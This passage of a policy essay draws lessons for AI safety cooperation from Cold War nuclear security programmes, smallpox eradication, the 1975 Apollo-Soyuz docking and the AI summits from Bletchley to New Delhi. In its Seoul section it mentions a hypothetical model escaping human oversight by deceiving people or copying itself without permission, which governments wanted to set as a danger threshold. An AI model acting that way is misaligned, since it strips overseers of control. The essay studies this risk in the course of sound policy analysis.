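|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | early 1960s | The United States described the basic design |
| Soviet Union | 1971 | The United States offered more, and the Soviets reportedly declined |
| France | early 1970s | American scientists told the French when their own designs were on the wrong track |
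| China | early 1980s | China asked, and the United States refused on legal grounds |
| China | 1990s | China asked again, and the United States refused for fear of revealing weapon designs |
| Pakistan | after 2001 | The United States withheld the locks but gave other security help worth about $100 million |

China's second request and the Pakistani case fit Ding's explanation fairly well. By the 1990s, American locks were closely tied to warhead design. Pakistan feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable Pakistani weapons. Pakistani engineers could have ruled that out only by examining the device in detail, which would have exposed what the Americans wanted to hide. The two countries settled on helicopters, night-vision equipment, radiation detectors and training.

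The United States refused China's first request for help with permissive action links (PALs). Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He recounts that Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s as a private citizen and was the first Westerner to go there. The Chinese let Agnew walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, and he brought back their request. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it to help.

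About half of American PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, so the department had a simple device it could share. Its legal argument also looks doubtful. The treaty forbids nuclear powers to help non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China did so in 1964. The argument is much stronger against helping Pakistan, which first tested in 1998. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had got help with PALs from Russia instead.

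Ding's explanation seems better at predicting what help a willing government can give than whether a government will be willing. The laboratory programmes of the 1990s are a harder test of the explanation because they involved complicated work with two countries at once.

### Working in Russia's weapons laboratories

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its nuclear complex ran short of money and fell into disorder. American officials feared that somebody would steal or sell plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make a bomb. Congress had just authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help Russia and other former Soviet states secure or destroy weapons and materials. This effort became the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the two senators who proposed it.

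In early 1992 the leaders of Russia's nuclear weapons complex began talks with the American laboratories, and Hecker visited the Russian equivalents of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design centres. The scientists began with shared physics, including fusion experiments driven by explosives, because Hecker considers research the best place to build trust. By 1994 they were working on protecting nuclear material, with strong support from Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy.

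Guarding nuclear material requires good bookkeeping as well as fences, cameras and radiation detectors at the exits. Soviet bookkeeping had been weak because the system relied mainly on guards and closed cities. Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should contain 105. If the staff measure 104.6, the shortfall of 0.4 kilograms is reason to suspect theft if their instruments are accurate to 0.1 kilograms, but it may be measurement error if they are accurate only to 0.5. With the less accurate instruments, an insider could remove a little every year without anyone noticing. American and Russian specialists therefore installed measuring equipment and computerised records as well as locks and gates.

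The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that the United States had spent about $2.2 billion helping Russia and some other countries secure nuclear material and warheads. By the end of 2006, it had helped secure 175 buildings that held nuclear material and 62 sites that held warheads. The figure of 175 was generous, because the Department of Energy counted a building as secure once it had the first, quick improvements, even if more were planned.

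The programme outlasted several periods of bad relations between the two governments. Russia let the original Nunn-Lugar agreement lapse in 2013 and accepted a narrower one. At the end of 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, Russia told the United States that it would stop nearly all the joint security work on Russian territory.

Russia fits Ding's explanation well, since experts who had come to know each other then did complicated work together. They also met as equals. After 1,054 American nuclear tests and 715 Soviet ones, neither side had much to learn from the other about weapons. But Russia was also short of money, and the US government was frightened enough to pay, so we can't tell from this case how far trust alone would have taken the scientists.

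### The Chinese programme

American and Chinese weapons scientists had been in touch for much longer. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to China's weapons programme, had worked in Copenhagen in the 1960s with Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos. Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years arranging visits in both directions. In 1988 he brought Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Five Americans toured the Chinese test site in 1990, and the Chinese knew that three of them worked on foreign intelligence.

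In March 1994 Hecker went to China to see whether its nuclear material was at risk as Russia's was. He found little of the turmoil he had seen in Russia, but safety and security at a civilian institute in Beijing were lax or non-existent. He proposed a programme to Curtis in the summer, and Robert Einhorn of the State Department approved it in late July. Yang advised Hecker to come as a scientist, so that he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. If he came as an official, he would have to go through the military, and Yang said there should be "no mixing".

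Hecker and four colleagues spent a week with the academy that October. Their hosts gave them a list of eight possible subjects, from lasers and shock waves to safeguarding nuclear materials. The State Department approved only work on non-proliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies supervised the programme, and most of them worried about spying and about China's links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Both governments also brought in civilian laboratories, and Hecker complains that the weapons scientists lost the close ties they had built.

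Even so, the two sides did some useful work. Their steering groups began meeting in 1995, and workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, showing Chinese officials and nuclear companies how to combine guards, sensors and accounting in one system.

### The Cox Report

The same year, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to include spying at the nuclear laboratories. Three years earlier a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American submarine-launched warhead.

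In January 1999 the committee completed a classified report, which concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

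A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, confirmed part of the charge. It found that China had obtained secret weapons information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, noting their possible value for safety and non-proliferation. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox committee for factual errors and unwarranted conclusions. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the relevant period and had championed the exchanges, is not neutral, but he points out that nobody has since proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at the laboratory.

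By then it made little difference. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, Chinese weapons scientists were interested, but their superior, General Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration could agree that it had been legal but not that both sides had benefited, because officials still believed the insinuations of the Cox Report. Qian would not drop the demand. The report had humiliated China's weapons pioneers by suggesting that they owed their success to theft, and many people in China had believed it too.

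Civilian cooperation recovered much better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. They also jointly developed a nuclear security training centre, which opened near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts met there again in July 2026, though rivalry had by then derailed official engagement on nuclear security.

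The Cox Report damaged the programme more than it damaged trust between the scientists. Those who had met in 1994 still wanted to work together ten years later, but their governments could not agree on one sentence about the past.

### Whether safety help strengthens a rival

Critics of this kind of help argue that a country less worried about theft and accidents can field its weapons more confidently. The history of PALs gives this objection some support. American generals resented the locks at first, but Bellovin recounts that they accepted them because they could then place weapons nearer the front line without the risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

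Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 weapons, each with a one in 100,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year. The chance of at least one unauthorised use that year is about one in 1,000. If locks cut the risk for each weapon to a tenth, the country could have 1,000 weapons before the total risk returned to its original level. But the extra 900 weapons would make a deliberate war far more destructive, even with locks.

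Supporters reply that the rival already has the weapons, and that everyone would suffer from a stolen or accidental bomb. This is convincing for guards and inventories, which don't make the weapons more capable. It is less convincing for the warhead itself. In 1994 Hecker's team concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if an accident sets off the conventional explosive at any single point. American advice on adding it would have been close to design advice. China was then developing smaller and lighter warheads, and it tested one of the new designs the week Hecker's group visited.

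A rival can also learn from ordinary visits. Hecker believes the Chinese were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the details of any weapon. China later rebuilt its weapons academy much like an American laboratory, with large experimental facilities, powerful computers and its own graduate school. He takes this as proof that China succeeded mainly through its own efforts. A critic could answer that the visits taught China something valuable that security officers could not have kept secret.

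Ending the contact did not obviously slow China's nuclear weapons programme. Chinese weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, and by 2026 China had perhaps 600 warheads. Meanwhile, the United States had lost one of its few sources of information about the programme, and Hecker can't tell how much of the improved security at China's civilian facilities reached its military ones.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case of PALs to AI. It accepts that the United States may want to make Chinese AI safer in its own national interest, but warns that technical help could also make that AI more capable, and suggests that risk management and incident reporting may be safer subjects. It also argues that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Both pieces of advice are hard to follow at once, because experts who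 avoid technical subjects have fewer chances to learn about each other's work.

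## Smallpox eradication and the joint spaceflight of 1975

Nuclear scientists who work with a rival always risk revealing something about weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together in two fields where that risk was easier to manage. Between 1958 and 1980 they helped eradicate smallpox, and in 1975 they docked two spacecraft in orbit.

### The Soviet proposal of 1958

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had stopped its spread at home by 1936, but travellers from Afghanistan and Iran kept bringing it back, and doctors recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957. Countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating in case it returned.

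In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states, to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had just returned to the Assembly after nine years away. The meeting was in Minneapolis, so Zhdanov began with a letter in which President Jefferson had predicted the end of smallpox. Zhdanov thought ten years would be enough, and his government offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The Assembly had rejected a similar idea as unrealistic in 1955, according to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, but it approved Zhdanov's plan unanimously in 1959.

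Very little money followed. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected areas would cost $97.7 million, but its smallpox budget for 1960 was about $191,000. Its leaders cared much more about malaria. Soviet delegates kept complaining, and in 1965 one said WHO treated smallpox "rather as a foster child".

The United States joined that year, partly by accident. It was already paying for measles vaccination in West Africa. Scientists at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) thought those countries could never afford to continue the vaccinations once the aid stopped, whereas the benefits of eradicating smallpox would be permanent. The White House also needed an initiative for a United Nations year of international cooperation. In November 1965 it announced a campaign against both diseases in 18 African countries.

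Neither superpower wanted to pay much through WHO. In 1966 the director-general asked for $2.4 million a year for smallpox. The Soviet Union backed a French proposal of about $1 million, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. Both proposals failed, and the larger budget passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

### Soviet vaccine and American money

WHO asked for an American to run the intensified programme, which began in 1967, and the job went to Donald Henderson of the CDC (*Smallpox Eradication* gives as the reason that the United States had pressed for it). One of his first colleagues in Geneva was a Soviet physician, G. P. Nikolaevskij. By then the CDC had recruited and trained 50 people for the African campaign. The two countries' contributions were very different:

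| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, mostly given directly to other countries, 1958–79 | over 1,400 million doses | over 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through WHO, 1967–84 | 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Recorded value of voluntary contributions, 1967–79 | $8.8 million | $25.0 million |

The dollar figures understate the Soviet share. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the history, WHO's accounts valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, although it cost $30 to $40 to make in an industrialised country. The National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease* probably overstates the Soviet share by crediting the Soviet Union with more than 80% of the vaccine needed. The Soviet Union gave about that share of the donated vaccine, but by 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were making some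 250 million doses a year.

Sweden also gave $15.7 million, much of it when the campaign in India was in trouble. Even so, in February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, Henderson wrote that he had no money to continue there beyond April or May. International aid from 1967 to 1979 totaled about $98 million. The United States alone was spending almost $150 million a year on routine vaccination at home, so it stood to save more than that total within a year of stopping.

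### What WHO added

The superpowers mostly gave away vaccine without WHO, whose more distinctive contribution was to apply one standard to everybody's vaccine. In 1967 it questioned laboratories around the world, and 59 replied. Only 31 reported that their last three batches were all strong enough when fresh, and only 16 reported that all three were still strong enough after four weeks at 37°C. Heat resistance matters a great deal in tropical villages without refrigerators. Technicians measured strength by putting the vaccine on the membrane of a chick embryo and counting the spots where the virus grew.

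From then on, a Dutch laboratory working for WHO tested samples of the vaccine donated by European producers, including the Soviet Union. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme* reports that a few Soviet batches failed before 1971 and a few Swiss ones in 1972. Both suppliers reviewed their methods, and the quality improved. Moscow presumably found it easier to accept this verdict from a Dutch laboratory that also failed Swiss vaccine than it would have from an American one.

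WHO also spread the use of an American needle that needed only a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine, so 25 million Soviet doses could protect 100 million people. The needle, developed by the Philadelphia drug company Wyeth, held a tiny drop of vaccine between two prongs, and vaccinators could learn to use it quickly. Wyeth waived its royalties on needles made for WHO.

The organisation was less helpful as a manager. The director-general privately doubted that eradication was possible. In 1966 senior staff cut the travel budget of Henderson's unit to $2,400 and restored it only after he offered to withdraw. (Henderson co-wrote the official history, so it gives his side of these quarrels.)

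### From vaccinating everyone to finding every case

Zhdanov's plan relied mainly on mass vaccination, and the 1966 plan added surveillance. Hospitals and clinics would report their smallpox cases every week, even if they had none. Staff would then trace where each patient had caught the disease and quickly vaccinate the people nearby. When a case appeared in a well-vaccinated district, staff knew that something had gone wrong there.

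Governments reported 60,956 smallpox cases in 1960 and just under 50,000 in 1964, but WHO had little confidence in these figures. The number of countries and territories where the disease was constantly present is more informative, and it fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 at the start of 1967. The last naturally occurring case was in 1977. Certification took longer, because WHO needed evidence from places that had told it very little. China had stopped transmission in the early 1960s, but WHO could confirm this only after a team visited in 1978. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated and recommended an end to vaccination.

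### The Soviet smallpox weapon

During the same decades, the Soviet Union was turning smallpox into a weapon. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly broke it for more than fifteen years, according to NTI. At about the time it signed, its leaders began a new programme that used genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

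Ken Alibek, who was deputy head of the programme's civilian arm before he left for the United States in 1992, gives the best-known account of the smallpox work. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls dozens of tons of plague and smallpox stored near Russian cities. The Independent reports his figure for smallpox as about 20 tons. These amounts rest largely on his word because the official records are still secret.

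A smallpox outbreak in 1971 may have come from a test of a Soviet smallpox weapon. Ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and the three who died were unvaccinated, according to the Herald-Standard's *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*. The outside world learned of the outbreak only when Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, announced a translation of the official Soviet report. The first patient had been on a research ship that passed near an island where the army tested biological weapons. No known document describes a smallpox test there that year, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*. But RFE/RL reported that Petr Burgasov, a retired general who had been a senior figure in the weapons programme, told a Moscow newspaper that a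 smallpox test had killed civilians, though he did not give the year.

Nobody in the eradication campaign had a right to look for any of this. WHO's laboratory tested the vaccine that Soviet factories sent, and its field staff looked for patients. The vaccine contains a different, milder virus called vaccinia, so testers could learn nothing from it about stocks of smallpox. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either. The Americans therefore learned almost nothing about what the Soviets were doing with smallpox elsewhere, despite twenty years of successful joint work against it.

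Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous. By 1985 no country routinely vaccinated civilians, and each year more people grew up with no protection.

The United States had good reason not to demand inspections before it joined. The Soviet Union had refused most inspections in the test ban talks and would very probably have refused these, and smallpox would have gone on killing people. The campaign could succeed without inspections because its result was visible in every village. But keeping the disease eradicated depends on what governments store in their laboratories, which only inspectors could have checked.

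### Two spacecraft and one docking ring

According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the joint spaceflight (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), American diplomats and intelligence officials warned NASA's engineers before their first talks in Moscow in 1970 to expect the Soviets to talk at length and then refuse to cooperate. But in May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed an agreement on cooperation in space that committed both countries to the flight.

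The engineers divided the work among joint groups, each covering a subject such as docking or communications. Progress was slow. According to *The Partnership*, Pete Frank, who chaired one of the groups on the American side, complained in his notes that he couldn't trust the translations and that everything took about twice as long to say in Russian. The communications engineers found that diagrams and pictures helped.

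The hardest mechanical problem was joining the ships. On earlier spacecraft, one ship carried a probe and the other a cone to receive it, so two ships with probes could not dock. The engineers instead designed an "androgynous" system, in which both ships carry much the same ring and either can take the active part. The active ship extends its ring. Guides on the two rings slide past each other and line them up, latches catch, and shock absorbers take up the remaining movement. The active ring then retracts, pulling the ships together until they form an airtight seal. This also meant neither superpower had to be the passive partner. Jenks, in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace*, treats the design as a political project as well as a technical one.

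The two sides had to agree on the parts that touched: the size of the docking ring, the shape of the guides and the position of the latches. The Americans proposed four guides in November 1971, the Soviets made a counterproposal, and the final ring had three. Each side could build what it liked behind the ring. The rings fitted even though the Americans used hydraulic shock absorbers and the Soviets used electromechanical ones.

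A jointly designed spacecraft would have revealed much more than a shared interface. Every part of a spacecraft affects the others; a heavier heat shield, for instance, leaves less weight for fuel. An American working on the fuel tanks would therefore have needed Soviet figures for the heat shield, the engines and eventually the rocket, which was closely related to a missile. With a shared interface, each side needs to know only how the other's ship behaves at the point of contact, and can redesign everything else without telling the other. The same reasoning applies to shared protocols for testing AI models.

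Designing a shared interface still required the two sides to exchange some information. To design the shock absorbers, engineers needed to know how heavy the other ship was and how fast it would approach. They also had to account for the difference in cabin air. Apollo held pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally held ordinary air at full sea-level pressure. NASA built a separate docking module that served as an airlock between them, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the time crews spent adjusting in the airlock. Three cosmonauts had died in a Soyuz in 1971, and American astronauts were going to enter one, so NASA also had to care about its safety.

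The ships docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days, during which the two crews carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA. *The Partnership* calls the flight a success as a first step towards routine joint missions and rescues. The next step did not come for twenty years, because relations between the governments worsened soon after the flight. The docking ring was meant to promote détente, and it remained in use long after détente had ended. Its Soviet designer, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, updated it in the 1990s so that American shuttles could dock with the Russian station Mir, and later versions served on the International Space Station.

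### The American law of 2011

The United States has taken a different approach to China. Since 2011, a law known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using government money for direct bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or affiliated organisations unless the FBI and Congress authorise it. Congress has renewed the ban every year.

The law has probably kept some American know-how out of Chinese hands, though there is no way to measure how much theft it prevented. It has not visibly held back China's space programme, which was the first to land on the far side of the Moon and now runs its own space station. China's crewed ships dock using a system similar to later Russian versions of the 1975 ring. An American ban could not stop China from learning from Russia or developing technology on its own.

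The law's harms are also hard to measure, because the two countries might have done little together anyway, but some are clear. In 2013 officials at a NASA research centre turned Chinese scientists away from an astronomy conference, and several American astronomers boycotted it. Wolf himself said the officials had misread the law, which does not cover multilateral meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. More seriously, NASA and its Chinese counterpart have had few chances to build the working relationships that a rescue in orbit would require. They can still arrange limited exchanges, and in 2021 they shared data on their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision.

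In 1972, engineers decided part by part what a rival could see. The 2011 law restricts work based on who the partner is, so a docking ring needs the same special permission as a rocket engine. That is simpler to enforce, and it makes sense if officials doubt that engineers can share one part of a project without exposing the rest. But it also blocks work that would reveal very little.

### An agreed goal and a clear test

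Both projects had a goal that the two governments could state in a sentence and a result that neither could easily dispute. Under the 1966 smallpox plan, a programme counted as a failure as long as the disease kept spreading, however many people it had vaccinated, which made it harder for officials to present a large number of doses as success. In the joint spaceflight, engineers knew within minutes whether the docking rings had worked.

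AI safety has no measure of success as clear as zero cases of smallpox. Researchers can agree that a model passed a test and still disagree about whether it is safe, because it may behave differently in use. The work also has no obvious end, because a safety method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. The smallpox virus, by contrast, changed so little that Jenner's basic vaccination method of 1796 still worked against it in 1977.

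## The AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

There was no agreed goal for AI safety when Britain planned the first AI safety summit in 2023, so the government's first objective was modest. It wanted countries to share an understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Governments have met three more times since then, and the agenda has changed with the host.

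| Summit | Who signed the main texts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | signed | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | signed both | attended, signed neither |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional bodies | refused | signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | signed | signed |

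### Whether to invite China

Britain had to decide early whether to invite China, the West's main rival in AI, to the Bletchley Park summit. In August 2023 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported, in *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit*, that Britain and Japan disagreed about the invitation. Japan held the presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that year. In September the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation during a row about alleged spying in Parliament. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it shut out one of the leading AI nations, according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*.

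Members of the governing Conservative Party objected to including China. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, wanted it excluded because it was not part of the "free world". The Independent reported that Liz Truss, the previous prime minister, said no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything it agreed at such a summit. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, replied a week before the meeting that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

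Britain was asking for a statement about risk and some support for research, not for promises that China could profitably break. That weakened Truss's objection and made the invitation fairly safe, but it also limited what Sunak could hope to get from it.

### Two days at Bletchley Park

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included the American vice president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and the heads of several leading AI companies. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the opening stage with China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui.

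Two weeks earlier, Raimondo's department had tightened limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Wu told the summit that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, took this as a reference to the chip controls. Wu also defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China.

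Both governments nevertheless signed that day's declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as signatories, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure to control them, and they were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to make national policies, which might differ.

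On the second day a smaller group backed a more practical measure, government-led testing of new models before and after release. The group included leaders from ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments also planned to develop common testing methods, exchange staff and share results with countries where companies would deploy the models. The text refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests", and China was not among the countries listed.

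Wu's ministry said the next day that he had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, although Britain had not listed him and he was missing from the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* offers several possible reasons for the omission. China did not back the testing agreement, and its ministry would not explain why. Britain may have wanted to show a united front, and Wu was junior to the other participants. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of "like-minded countries".

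Sunak told reporters that some people had said Britain shouldn't invite China and others had said China would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". China did agree to the declaration, which acknowledged that a danger existed, but it did not join Britain's allies in agreeing to examine particular models for that danger.

The summit also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which all the countries present, including China, welcomed. Britain launched the first AI safety institute. Participants raised several tougher ideas but left them for later summits. These included requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, giving voluntary commitments legal force, and letting governments test models while companies were still training them.

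Outside experts disagreed about how much the American and Chinese signatures meant. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who saw the two countries coming together had missed the bigger picture of something close to economic war over AI. He added that American diplomats often complain that China subordinates shared problems, such as climate and space debris, to its rivalry with the United States. Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. The nuclear precedents support Trager's point that rivals can work together, but they also support Drexel's worry, since the American and Chinese weapons laboratories lost most of their contact after a political scandal.

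### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration and agreed to build a network of their AI safety institutes. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in person but did not sign it. Nor did Brazil or Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

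*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reprints the ministers' text, which was more specific than anything from Bletchley. Ministers planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which a model would be severely dangerous without safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

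Sixteen companies accepted the same deadline when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. One was Zhipu.ai, a Chinese company, although China's government signed nothing in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If safeguards could not keep the risk low enough, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government.

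Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would let a biology student make a dangerous virus. Before release, the company compares students who use the model with students who have only a search engine. If the first group gets much further, the company adds safeguards and tests again. If the safeguards fail, it has to hold the model back. But the company designs the test and decides what "much further" means. It promised to take advice on thresholds from its home government and others only "as appropriate", so it could easily set a threshold that its next model will not reach.

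The best count of who kept the promise comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four more companies joined after Seoul, making twenty, and by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve had published a policy:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI
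- Naver, from South Korea
- G42, from the United Arab Emirates

Samsung, Zhipu.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute all signed in Seoul and are not among the twelve.

So twelve signatories, or 60%, had done the easiest part, which was publishing a policy. Even that figure probably overstates the summit's effect, because several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the first summit. A company that published a careful policy and then ignored it would also still count among the twelve.

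### From catastrophe to investment

France gave the third summit a different purpose and dropped "safety" from the title, calling it the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract money, and that France announced more than €109 billion in investment. The size of the meeting suited those aims but made agreement harder.

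The Paris declaration was mostly about spreading access to AI, protecting jobs and limiting environmental damage. Fifty-eight countries signed on the day, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025); CSIS gives a total of 61. Signatories agreed to set up a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work.

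China signed the third summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier, reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral governance, inclusivity and the environment. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain, which had started the summit series, said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The Future of Life Institute had also urged governments not to sign because the text was so vague, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

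The declaration did not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Many companies had published their safety frameworks by then, but none presented one at the summit, where they showed new products instead. Researchers discussed loss of control at side events that few of the leaders had reason to attend. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to stop.

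India hosted the fourth summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and hundreds of thousands of people took part, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped middle powers could keep a few American and Chinese companies from taking most of the benefits of AI.

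This time the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed it at first, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. Secure and trustworthy AI is one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources. The declaration contains several voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

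The change of subject is defensible, because most countries have no frontier AI company to regulate and gain little from a meeting about models built elsewhere. Delegates had already raised access to AI at Bletchley, where partners including Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. But the Paris and New Delhi summits let the earlier work lapse when they could have added these subjects to it.

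China seems willing to sign declarations about catastrophic risk, as it did at Bletchley, but it stayed out of the agreements in which governments planned to test models together or define dangerous capabilities. Britain and its allies had designed the joint testing plans mainly for themselves, so it is hard to say whether China objected to the work itself or to the countries involved.

### The summits on military AI

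The Bletchley series left out military AI almost entirely. The Netherlands and South Korea had already started a separate series on it, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). None of REAIM's texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | yes | no |
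| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | no | no |

Sources differ slightly on the number of states involved at The Hague. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, while *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) reported more than 60. Human rights experts complained that the text did not address drones that could kill without human intervention.

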